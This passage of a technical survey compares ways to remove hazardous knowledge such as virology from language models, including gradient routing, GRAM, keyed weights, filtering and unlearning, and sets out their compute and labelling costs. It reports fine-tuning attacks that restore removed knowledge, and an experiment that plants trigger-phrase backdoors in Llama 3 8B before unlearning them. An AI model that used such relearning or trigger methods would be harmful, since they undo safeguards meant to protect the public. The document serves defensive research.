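In ordinary training, every text can change every weight. The training program computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that text, and then moves all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on the text. In its simplest form, the update is

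$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,m(x)\odot\nabla_\theta L(\theta;x)$$

where η is the learning rate and ⊙ multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry. The mask *m*(*x*) has one entry for each weight. An entry of 0 leaves the weight unchanged, and an entry of 1 lets it change as usual. For a virology paper, the mask would be 1 only for the weights reserved for virology.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a model with 28 million parameters and a collection of children's stories. They wanted to remove the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When every such story had a label, filtering was the hardest method to undo. When some labels were missing, gradient routing did better than filtering, even after the researchers fine-tuned the models on 64 of the removed stories. But gradient routing made the model worse at the other stories.

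They attribute the result with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled forest stories gives the reserved units features that also help predict unlabelled ones. Because those units already contribute to the predictions on an unlabelled forest story, the rest of the network has less to learn from it.

They also tested virology in a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing only 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to reserved units. Deleting the units raised the loss by 1.69 on WMDP biology papers and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary educational text. They repaired the model with 32 steps of training on ordinary text, then fine-tuned it on two WMDP papers, which is a very weak attack. The loss was then 0.18 above its original value on virology and 0.03 above on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation gave almost the same result,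 so the removal went beyond those words.

### Masking and mislabelled text

The original method blocks gradients at the activations of a few layers. This disturbs training in earlier layers and still lets target-domain text change some shared weights. Shilov and colleagues instead compute the whole gradient, then set it to zero for the shared weights in every layer. They call this selective gradient masking.

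The method treats text in three ways, depending on its label. Text labelled as target-domain updates only the reserved weights. When the model trains on text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Unlabelled text, which can make up most of the corpus, uses and updates the whole network.

To measure how well this copes with missed labels, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target domain. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated

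$$\text{leakage}=\frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{Spanish tokens that the labels missed}}$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With selective gradient masking, the team trained a model with 64 million parameters on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.007. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The gradients fit the absorption account, since unlabelled Spanish changed the reserved weights much more than unlabelled English did.

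The second experiment used English Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. Wikipedia's own classifier gave each article one topic, so an article filed under medicine could still contain a lot of biology. The table compares the resulting models using compute ratios, where 1 matches a model trained normally on everything:

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | Other subjects |
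|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out biology | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Filtering out biology and the three related subjects | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept far more of the related subjects than the broad filter. But the narrow filter kept even more of them and still left little biology in the model. Models trained with either filter score above 1 on other subjects because the training time freed by filtering went to those subjects.

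Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it matched the ordinary model on biology. This took 13 million biology tokens for a model unlearned with RMU, 85 million for the narrow filter, and 92 million each for the broad filter and masking. Part of masking's resistance came from its slightly weaker general ability. When they compared the masked model with less-trained filtered models of equal general ability, it needed about as many biology tokens as the narrowly filtered one, and its biology loss fell faster at first. Some of the biology was therefore suppressed rather than removed. By the cost formula used earlier for fine-tuning attacks, training a model of this size on 92 million biology tokens and as much other text would still cost only about a dollar.

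Masking is less suitable for a developer who also wants a version that keeps the domain. Before the reserved weights were deleted, the Wikipedia model's compute ratio on biology was only 0.15, so it would have been of little use to a biologist. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights raised this ratio to 0.70, but it also raised the ratio after deletion from 0.01 to 0.12.

### GRAM

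Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), published in July 2026, to give both versions from one training run. It adds small modules to each layer's MLP, a block of units that processes each token separately. The original block is the core, and each target domain gets one auxiliary module per layer. The output of a layer's block is

$$h_{\text{out}}=E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}})+\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

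where *E* stands for the core or a module, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if module *i* is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router to choose between modules. During training, the label on each batch of text decides which parts are active and which of them change:

| Batch | Active parts | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | Core, sometimes with one random module | All active parts |
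| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module always, core some of the time |
| Unlabelled text | Core and all modules | Everything |

Here the core includes all the shared weights, such as those for attention. Running a random module on some general batches trains the core to work with modules on or off. The main experiment ran a random module on a fifth of general batches, and half of its virology batches changed the core.

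Letting virology data change the core improves the full model but worsens the separation. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues went from letting no target-topic batches change the core to letting all of them do so. The compute ratio on general stories rose from 0.90 to 0.97, while the ratio on removed topics rose from 0.69 to 0.89. A GRAM core has therefore learned directly from the target domain, unlike a model trained on perfectly filtered text, so fine-tuning tests are especially important.

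The team calculates the compute ratio by inverting a fitted power law, much as Rathi and Radford do for compute slowdown. But the team fits the law to an ordinary model's loss throughout training rather than to the final losses of several models. The ratio rarely gets close to 0 for a removed domain, because the model still learns from general text the grammar and common words that make up much of any virology paper.

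The fullest figures are for the children's stories. The model had 26 million parameters, and four of the 48 story topics were targeted for removal. The attack fine-tuned each model on 128 stories per removed topic. LoRA here means training a core model on filtered text, freezing it, and adding a low-rank adapter for each target. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that maximises entropy, and DEMix is an older modular design.

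| Method | General topics | Targets kept | Targets removed | Targets removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was almost indistinguishable from filtering, while fine-tuning undid nearly all of MaxEnt's effect. DEMix did badly even on the topics it was meant to keep. It has no shared core block, so each expert had to learn basic language from its own data.

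### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters and four targets: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. The corpus had about 16 billion tokens of general web text, papers and code, plus 40 million for each target. Some of the general papers had the same format as the target papers, so a gap between the two would reflect subject matter rather than format.

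Roland and colleagues made five versions with each method, one with no targets and four with one target each. GRAM and LoRA roughly matched filtering on general text, on the targets they kept and on those they removed. With the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio on virology was about 0.98. The team then fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed domain, about half a million tokens, for up to 200 passes and kept the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted this fine-tuning well, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect.

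LoRA's good result weakens the case for GRAM. If labels are accurate, a developer can filter the corpus, publish the core model and keep the adapters for approved users. GRAM had two advantages. Its four modules worked well in combination, giving 16 possible versions of the model, whereas switching on several adapters at once made LoRA worse in every domain. GRAM was also less affected by missing labels. When the team removed half the labels in a test with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio on removed targets was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM's ratio on general text was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

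Those missing labels were spread evenly over the data. A real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as forum posts about viruses, and the module may absorb these less well if they differ from the labelled papers. The labelling errors in the Wikipedia experiment were more natural, but its topics were broad and the model was small.

### Larger models and small attacks

Roland and colleagues also compared GRAM, LoRA and filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, each time keeping virology and removing the other three targets. In larger models, all three methods removed more and fine-tuning restored less. The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general language from a specialised paper, which they could also learn from other text, while larger models learn more of the specialised content. The comparison did not include unlearning,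 and each method had only one training run at each of the two largest sizes.

GRAM's 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on virology, probably because the team changed how it combined gradients. In smaller models, gradients from general text had leaked into the modules' updates and weakened their training. In a separate test at 200 million parameters, fixing the leak raised GRAM's compute ratio on the targets it kept from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly affected what it removed.

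The trend in fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the attack stayed the same size while the training data grew. The attack used half a million tokens, which was about a fifth of the text on each target in the smallest model's corpus but 0.2 per cent in the largest model's. Roland and colleagues say that this represents a limited adversary and that more data or computation should partly restore even a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens in their attack, and nobody appears to have tried an attack close to that size on GRAM.

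### Capabilities behind a key

Turning a module off restricts access to the domain only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who has the full weights can turn it back on, so a developer who publishes a GRAM model has to delete the module first. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tiered language model, in which the developer publishes all the weights but using the extra capability requires a secret key.

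The key is a list of swaps. It exchanges attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) and MLP units between layers, rearranging about 5 per cent of the weights without changing their values. Swapping parts of a finished model would ruin it, so El Feghali and colleagues train both arrangements together on public text. They then train the swapped weights on private data, using

$$L=L_{\text{private}}(\text{keyed})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{before}}\,\|\,p_{\text{after}}\right)$$

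The first term improves the keyed model on the private data. The second penalises changes in the public model's predictions on public text, and β sets the weight of this penalty.

In a model with 650 million parameters, the keyed version learned Spanish while the public version did not improve at it. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies, which only its keyed version could recall. When the researchers fine-tuned the public version on half of the biographies, it recalled none of the other half, even after 100 passes. Applying part of the key also failed unless they used more than 90 per cent of it.

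These results are encouraging, but invented biographies are a favourable test because one person's salary can't be inferred from another's. Facts in virology are connected, so an attack on half of them might help recover the rest. El Feghali and colleagues offer no cryptographic proof and did not try a systematic search for the key. They found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which weights the key moves, but not where it moves them. A leaked key also could not be revoked, because people would already have the weights.

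The public version lacked Spanish because its pretraining text was English. For it to lack virology, a developer would first have to filter virology out of that text, which the method does not do, and then add the virology under the key.

### Separately trained experts

Another approach gives each dataset its own part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixture of experts, in which a router picks a few blocks, called experts, to process each token. Each data owner copies the MLP blocks of a shared public model and trains only the copy and the copy's entry in the router. Because the experts start from a working language model, they don't have to learn basic language from scratch, as DEMix's experts do.

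Removing an expert and its router entry deletes every weight that the expert's dataset changed. As with SISA, this guarantees that the dataset's influence is gone, without relying on gradient routing to confine it to those weights. Shi and colleagues built models with up to 37 billion parameters, much larger than any in the GRAM experiments. The added experts improved average results on 31 tasks by 41 per cent over the public model.

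The guarantee covers a dataset rather than a domain. If the public corpus or another expert's data contains virology, dropping the virology expert leaves that knowledge in place. In their experiments, Shi and colleagues used a classifier to remove news articles from the public text, then trained a news expert on them. A developer would have to do the same for virology, and the shared model would still be trained on any papers the classifier missed.

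### Choosing the domains in advance

All these methods require the developer to name the domain before the relevant training begins. If a developer reserves a module for virology and later becomes worried about toxic chemistry, the chemistry knowledge will be spread through the core. Roland and colleagues describe *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) as taking a finer-grained approach, using sparse masks to isolate many individual facts. This could allow more selective deletion, but deleting individual facts may not remove a whole field, which consists of more than facts.

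Reserving extra modules as a precaution may do little harm. When Roland and colleagues increased the number of target topics in the children's stories from 4 to 20, the compute ratio on general topics stayed at about 0.88. Removal became somewhat weaker, partly because each topic had less data. The developer would still need examples of every domain. Switching off a virology module could also remove vaccine research along with dangerous methods.

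It is also unclear whether the separation remains after the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models and measured only prediction loss. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in a production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

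## What does each route cost in computing and labelling?

A developer has to build removable modules into a model before training it, so adding them to a finished model means paying for a second training run. The rule that gave the cost of fine-tuning attacks also gives the number of operations in a full run:

$$C\approx 6ND$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token (a multiplication and an addition) and in about four more when the training program computes the gradient. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

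Real runs can take more than 6 operations per parameter and token. O'Brien and colleagues measured 8.32, mainly because they repeated some calculations to save memory. One of their runs took 15,632 processor-hours. Scaling up from that run suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model would take about 500,000 hours on H100 processors, which would cost about $2 million at $4 an hour.

### Removing a domain from a finished model

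Unlearning over 300 million tokens would take 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, or 1/50,000 of the computation used in the original training run. One processor could do it in about ten hours, for $40. The token count is a high estimate, since Lee and colleagues used at most about a million tokens to unlearn each WMDP domain from Gemma-2-2B (90 steps of 40 passages, with up to 256 tokens per passage).

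Finding good settings takes more computing than the final unlearning run. Lee and colleagues tried eight learning rates for each method on their small models, and Roland and colleagues tuned two settings for each version of the model. But a hundred trials of 300 million tokens each would use only 0.2 per cent as much computing as the original training run.

The gap between retraining and unlearning is much narrower for small models with small datasets. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining an image classifier on a standard set of photographs took 701 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for the paper's own unlearning method and 8 seconds for the fastest alternative. These timings are rough because several jobs shared a processor. The gap is wider for language models because their pretraining corpora are so much larger than the forget sets.

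Filtering requires the developer to repeat all 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> training operations and also to prepare and run the filter. The most compute-intensive filter for which O'Brien and colleagues give a figure took 2.62 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or 0.83 per cent of their training run. About 70 per cent of this went on preparing the classifier, mostly by having language models write and label examples. Preparing the classifier need not take more computing for a larger corpus, but running it does. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the same filter would take about 0.3 per cent of the training run, assuming it flagged the same share of the text.

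However, counting operations understates how much processor time filtering took. The run used 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,900 processor-hours, which is 18 per cent of the processor time for training. On average, the processors performed less than a twentieth as many operations per hour as they did in training. Part of the job was a keyword search, which runs on ordinary CPUs, so a better-organised pipeline could probably avoid much of this H100 time.

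Token filtering takes more operations because the classifier has to process the whole corpus, while the document classifier sees only what the keyword search flags. Running a classifier with *n* parameters takes about 2*n* operations per token, so its share of the training cost is

$$\frac{2nD}{6ND}=\frac{n}{3N}$$

The two halves of Rathi and Radford's best classifier have about 224 million parameters each, so applying it to the example corpus would take just under 2 per cent of the training run's compute. Using the 9-billion-parameter model that supplied their original labels would take over a third of the training run's compute.

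UNDO at full strength saves less computing than the published figure, 60 to 80 per cent of the cost of training an oracle, suggests. Lee and colleagues calculated it by comparing numbers of training steps, which leaves out the teacher's work. A teacher of the same size as the student adds about 2*N* operations per token, so the cost of distilling on a token, relative to ordinary training, is

$$\frac{6N+2N}{6N}=\frac{4}{3}$$

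Including the teacher's computing raises the estimate from 60–80 per cent to 80–107 per cent. These figures apply if a distillation step covers as much text as a pretraining step, as it did in the arithmetic experiment. In the Korean experiment, the listed settings give 240 passages per distillation step and 400 per pretraining step, which would lower the estimate. UNDO at full strength therefore takes about as much computing as filtering and retraining, or somewhat less. Unlearn-and-Distill, which trains a new student on the whole corpus, takes about a third more computing than the original run.

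A developer could save the teacher's predictions and reuse them for several students. But storing a two-byte probability for each of 100,000 possible tokens at every position in the example corpus would take three million terabytes. Storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens would take far less space, though it could change what the student learns.

### When the developer was going to train or distil anyway

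These totals are the full cost of replacing a finished model. If the developer already plans to train a new model, removal adds only the cost of the filter. The same applies to distillation, where the only addition is unlearning the teacher. The table gives each cost as a share of the original training run:

| Route | Extra run for a finished model | Added to a run already planned |
|---|---|---|
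| Unlearning on 300 million tokens | 0.002% (no new run) | 0.002% |
| Document filtering | 100.3% | 0.3% |
| Token filtering | About 102% | About 2% |
| UNDO at full strength | 80–107% | Does not apply |
| Unlearn-and-Distill | 133% | 0.002%, if the plan is to distil |
| Rollback over the last 9% of training | 9%, plus the filter | Does not apply |

How often a developer releases models affects which column matters. Suppose a developer trains a new model every three months on much the same corpus. An extra run would cost $2 million, and the resulting model would be replaced within three months. The developer would probably do better to unlearn virology from the current model as a stopgap and filter the data for the next one. A developer who trains a model every two years would rely on the stopgap for much longer, so the extra run is easier to justify.

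Frequent releases also spread the work of filtering over more models. Once the corpus is filtered, the developer can train every later model on it and only has to check new documents. A new target domain, however, requires another classifier and another pass through the whole corpus. The developer has to repeat unlearning for every model, but can reuse the same forget set.

If a developer already plans to distil a model, unlearning the domain in the teacher first can add very little computing. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, distillation takes 6 × 8 + 2 × 70 = 188 billion operations per token, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for 15 trillion tokens. Unlearning the teacher on 300 million tokens would add less than 0.005 per cent. But any ability that the unlearning damages in the teacher may also be weaker in the student, and the student must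 not relearn virology from later training text.

For a developer who had no plan to distil, it matters whether distillation gives a better model than ordinary training on the same compute budget. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. Distillation gave the better model if a teacher already existed or would serve many students, but only up to a compute budget that rose with the student's size. If the developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was better.

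A developer who wants to remove virology from a finished model already has the teacher, so the computing used to train it doesn't count. But Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data or computing. The example uses about 30 times as many tokens as their largest experiments, so distillation may have no advantage at that scale. Their experiments used ordinary teachers, and an unlearned teacher could be less effective.

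### Labelling a sample or a corpus

UNDO mainly saves labelling, since only the sample used in unlearning needs labels. In the Korean experiment, unlearning took 100 steps with four documents in each batch. Somebody could read a forget set of 400 documents in about a week and remove any that didn't belong.

Nobody could check a filter that thoroughly. O'Brien and colleagues ran a keyword search over 410 million pretraining documents and flagged about 35 million. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need almost 300 working years. The 15-trillion-token corpus has about 30 times as many documents in total, if they are of similar length.

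However, machines did most of the labelling. Of the 198,184 documents used to train the classifier, about 74,000 came with labels from existing datasets, mainly the biology papers that accompany WMDP. Language models produced about 64,000 more by rewriting papers and labelled the remaining 60,000 web pages. Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier on 8.2 million tokens from 128,000 documents, all labelled by machine.

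Filtering and unlearning can therefore start from the same collection of expert-labelled papers. If a domain has no such collection, developers would have to pay for one whichever route they chose. WMDP cost at least $200,000, which is about a tenth of the price of the example training run and thousands of times the price of one unlearning run.

Filtering also requires building and checking a classifier that can handle all the other kinds of text in the corpus. O'Brien and colleagues set aside about 30,000 labelled documents for tuning their filter and another 30,000 for testing it. A forget set that contains only papers may also fail to cover other kinds of writing, but adding a few hundred forum posts to it is easier than making sure a classifier recognises such posts across a whole corpus.

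GRAM also uses labels throughout pretraining. Labelling took Roland and colleagues almost no work because they labelled whole datasets by source, so every paper from a virology collection counted as virology. A developer with a mixed web corpus would need a classifier, as for filtering. Since GRAM was less affected than filtering when half the labels were missing, the developer might be able to accept a classifier that takes fewer resources.

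### Fine-tuning, evaluation and delay

After pretraining a new model, the developer has to repeat the fine-tuning that taught the old one to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, then evaluate the result. For Olmo 3, everything after the pretraining stages took about nine of the 56 days of work. At the same ratio, fine-tuning would add four days to the roughly three weeks needed to pretrain the example model on a thousand H100s. Unlearning might weaken some of what fine-tuning taught the model, but repairing that should take much less work than starting again.

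Testing whether the removal lasts can cost more than unlearning, since a single attack with 300 million tokens uses as much computation as the unlearning run. Lee and colleagues designed seven kinds of attack for Gemma. Trying each on the example model at ten learning rates, with 300 million tokens per run, would cost about $2,800, which is 70 times the price of the unlearning run but little compared with $2 million.

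Mistakes are also more expensive with filtering. A developer who chooses the wrong settings for unlearning can try again the next day, but one whose filter is too weak or too broad may not find out until the new model has been trained, and correcting it could require another run. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with several combinations of filters under a computing contract worth $476,000. At $4 an hour, one of their runs would cost about $63,000. Few developers would compare that many filters on a model that costs $2 million to train, so most would probably test them on smaller models first.

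These figures don't include the effects of delay. While the new model is being trained, the developer must either keep the old one in use, with the virology still in its weights, or withdraw it and lose its benefits.

### Several versions of one model

Some developers want several versions of a model to serve users with different needs. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version, whereas Roland and colleagues got all five of their versions from one GRAM run. In the example, five filtered models would take 3.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and cost about $10 million, compared with about $2 million for GRAM.

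How much computation GRAM saves depends on how many versions of the model the developer wants. It would halve the computation needed to produce one version with virology and one without, but would save nothing if the developer wanted only the version without. A filtered core model with low-rank adapters offers this saving too, since it also took no more computation in total than one ordinary training run.

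GRAM's modules add a little computation during training. In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had 49 million parameters, about 6 per cent as many, and was active only for some batches. Roland and colleagues kept the total computation equal by training on slightly less text. Based on their settings, the reduction would be 1 to 2 per cent. Building the method into a large developer's training system would also take considerable engineering work, which they list as a limitation.

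Unlearning takes the least computing to produce five versions, but not to run them. As with filtering, each version is a separate model, so the developer has to store and serve five times as many parameters as for a single model. GRAM's four modules together add only about 25 per cent to an ordinary model's parameters. The difference matters most for versions with few users, because a separate copy takes up processor memory even when nobody is using it.

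### How large a forget set would make unlearning as expensive as retraining

Unlearning takes so little compute in these examples because it uses so little text. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) estimates the number of steps by multiplying the size of the set by the number of passes over it, then dividing by the batch size. The same reasoning gives a break-even point for a developer who unlearns on every target-domain text in the corpus.

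Suppose the target domain makes up a share *f* of a corpus of *D* tokens. Unlearning passes over all of it *k* times, with *r* retain-set tokens for each forget-set token, so it processes *kfD*(1 + *r*) tokens. Retraining processes the rest of the corpus once, which is (1 − *f*)*D* tokens. If each token costs the same in both cases, the two routes cost the same when

$$kf(1+r)=1-f\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\frac{1}{1+k(1+r)}$$

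With three passes (*k* = 3) and equal amounts of forget and retain text (*r* = 1), the break-even share is 1/7. In the example, retraining would take less computing than unlearning only if the forget set contained more than 2.1 trillion tokens. With ten passes, the break-even share falls to 1/21.

Compute per token also varies between methods. In experiments on Gemma, Lee and colleagues kept the model's predictions on retained text close to the original model's, which requires running both models. That adds about a third to the compute for each retain-set token and lowers the break-even share for three passes from one seventh to one eighth. If the developer replaces the deleted text so that the new model trains on the full 15 trillion tokens, retraining takes slightly more compute and the break-even share in the basic case rises to one sixth.

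Even under a very broad definition, virology's share would fall below every figure except the one for ten passes. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword search flagged 8.42 per cent of documents. If those documents held the same share of the tokens, three passes over them with an equal amount of retain text would take about 51 per cent of the original run's computation, and retraining on the rest would take about 92 per cent.

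The formula is only an illustration, because developers rarely unlearn on every relevant text. A small sample of the forget set is often enough to suppress the domain. If virology made up 1 per cent of the example corpus, it would come to 150 billion tokens, and the 300 million tokens used for unlearning would equal 0.2 per cent of that. If virology made up 10 per cent and the same sample was enough, unlearning would still cost $40. Developers therefore seldom choose between unlearning and retraining on computing costs alone.

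## At what size does unlearning stop being the better option?

Compute does not in practice limit how large a target a developer can unlearn, because a small forget set can represent a large domain. Any limit has to come from the target knowledge that unlearning fails to remove or the other knowledge or abilities it destroys, and both depend on what "size" means.

### Three ways to measure a target

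The size of a target can mean the number of items in it (people, facts or books), its share of the training tokens, or its overlap with knowledge that the model should keep. A target can be large by one measure and small by another. In experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues, Korean was a far larger target by token count than multiplication and division, yet unlearning it barely affected English. Unlearning multiplication and division damaged addition and subtraction, which overlap with them.

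The number of items mainly affects how much work it takes to find the text, and one item can be scattered over many documents. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) searched a 10-billion-token mid-training corpus for word-for-word overlaps with about 4,600 songs and books. The median work shared text with 119 documents, and one shared text with 45,338. Lines from the song "Never Gonna Give You Up" appeared in a code file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. A developer who deletes only the lyrics pages would miss most of these.

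The target's share of training tokens determines how much text a filter deletes. It also determines how much compute unlearning needs if the developer uses every relevant text, which is the assumption behind the break-even formula. A larger share also makes rollback less useful, because the target is more likely to appear near the start of training.

Overlap affects how much useful knowledge any method destroys and whether the model can infer the removed facts from what remains. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model retains the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can recover the unlearned fact. The paper found that such related knowledge made unlearning much less effective, even when the model had low confidence in it.

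Removing one fact properly can therefore mean removing several others. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) tested this on a model with 27 billion parameters, using two forget sets of 236 examples each. One covered only the target facts, and the other also included supporting facts. Unlearning was more effective with the second set under all five methods tested. Scores improved by 0.03 to 0.17, compared with first-set scores of 0.72 to 0.89. The second set also did more damage to nearby knowledge under every method. With plain gradient ascent, for example, the score for nearby knowledge was 0.86 for the first set and 0.75 for the second. Both sets were the same size, so the difference came from which facts they contained.

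### What happens as forget sets grow

*ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tested the removal of 10 to 1,000 facts. On one dataset, its score for remaining knowledge of the targeted facts (lower is better) stayed at or below 1 for up to 200 facts and reached 6.7 at 1,000. The score for facts that should have stayed the same fell from 20.6 to 12.2, and more than half of that drop came in the first 50 facts. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, stayed at about 13.1 for up to 100 facts and then rose to 14.3, so a test of general ability could miss the early damage to other knowledge.

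On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, developers usually try to remove between 1 and 10 per cent of the authors. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) uses 10 per cent because it is harder to unlearn successfully. One method it tests is negative preference optimisation (NPO), a version of gradient ascent that eases off once the forgotten text has become much less likely than it was originally. NPO removed the authors well, but general ability fell substantially as the forget set grew. Lizzo and Heck's own method, which finds and removes the directions in the weights that encode the facts, passed the benchmark's test of forgetting with almost no loss of general ability. How much general ability a model loses with a larger forget set therefore depends heavily on the method.

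Models that process images as well as text follow a similar pattern. In *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught two such models facts about 20 invented people, then made them unlearn one to four of those people (5 to 20 per cent). With all five unlearning methods, a larger forget set led to better forgetting but worse recall of the remaining people. They also used the model's probabilities to rank the true answers about the forgotten people against other possible answers. As the forget set grew, the true answers moved up this ranking, even though the model gave them less often. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the stronger unlearning was hiding the knowledge rather than removing it.

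In August 2026, Jha and colleagues tried to stop six models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from reciting particular songs and books. They targeted 50 works for most models. They counted a passage as recitable if the model, given 100 characters of the work, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to exactly the next 100. When the forget set came from the targeted works themselves, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, removed 99 per cent of their recitable passages on average. It also removed 86 per cent of the recitable passages in works they had not targeted.

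Few developers would mind if a model could no longer recite other people's lyrics, but accuracy on questions about the works' contents also fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, from starting scores between 22 and 35 per cent, and general ability fell by 5.5 points. With SimNPO, forget sets that the team assembled by searching the training corpus worked much less well, removing about a fifth of the recitable passages in the requested works and a slightly larger share in the others.

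The team then doubled the request to 100 works for two of the models. They compared SimNPO with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains a model to copy its own earlier predictions with the forgotten words marked down. The table shows the loss of recitable passages from other works and the average change on six tests of general ability:

| Model and method | Other works, 50 removed | Other works, 100 removed | General ability, 50 removed | General ability, 100 removed |
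|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, UNDIAL | 90% | 93% | −0.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SimNPO | 100% | 99% | −10.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 91% | 94% | −15.6 | −29.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, UNDIAL | 83% | 88% | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 8B, SimNPO | 83% | 73% | −3.9 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, RMU | 26% | 50% | −0.7 | −2.4 |

Doubling the request from 50 to 100 works nearly doubled RMU's damage to Llama's general ability and made little difference with UNDIAL. With SimNPO, the larger request did less damage, which is hard to explain by size. The two requests covered different samples of works, so the result may depend on which works each one included. Recitation of other works had already fallen so far at 50 works that it could not fall much further, except with RMU on Qwen. In that case, RMU removed only a quarter of the requested passages at 50 works and just under half at 100.

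### When more examples help

A forget set can grow because the developer wants to remove more things, or because the developer has found more examples of the same thing. In the experiments on authors, invented people and songs, the target itself grew. *RapidUn* (Zhao, Lin and Zhao, 2025) kept the target fixed. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to respond to certain trigger phrases with science fiction, then tried to remove this behaviour using a few examples. Before unlearning, the trigger phrases in the training data worked 84 per cent of the time. Gradient ascent combined with a retain set reduced this to 39 per cent with 10 examples and 25 per cent with about 40. The researchers' own method, which gives more weight to the most influential examples, reduced it to 24 and 15 per cent. More examples of one behaviour probably help the training process pick out what the unwanted responses have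 in common.

Even for this small target, unlearning was less thorough than retraining. Repeating the fine-tuning without the planted examples cut the success rate to 5 per cent. On a larger dataset, repeating the fine-tuning took ten hours and lowered the success rate by 97 percentage points, while Zhao and colleagues' method took eight minutes and lowered it by 29.

For some targets, a few examples are enough. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr-7B with only a random 5 per cent of the WMDP forget set. With longer training, this worked almost as well as using the full set. A small subset that can replace the full set is called a coreset, and for biology it would be about 1,200 of the 24,453 papers. This helps developers who have few labelled examples. It may also mean that shallow suppression is enough to pass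 the WMDP test, since the model only has to learn which texts should trigger garbled activations. The experiment did not test whether knowledge unlearned with 5 per cent of the papers is as hard to restore as knowledge unlearned with all of them.

Larger models may also lose less of the knowledge they should keep. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) unlearned a tenth of TOFU from Qwen2.5 models of several sizes. Forgetting was about equally good at every size, and the larger models kept more of their other knowledge. Kwon and colleagues also found that the larger model kept more, but it was harder to unlearn from. After NPO, their 7-billion-parameter model still answered 22 per cent of direct questions about the people it was meant to forget and 50 per cent of those about the others, compared with 36 and 63 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter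 model. Both models had the same number of training passes at the same learning rate, so the larger one may have needed more training.

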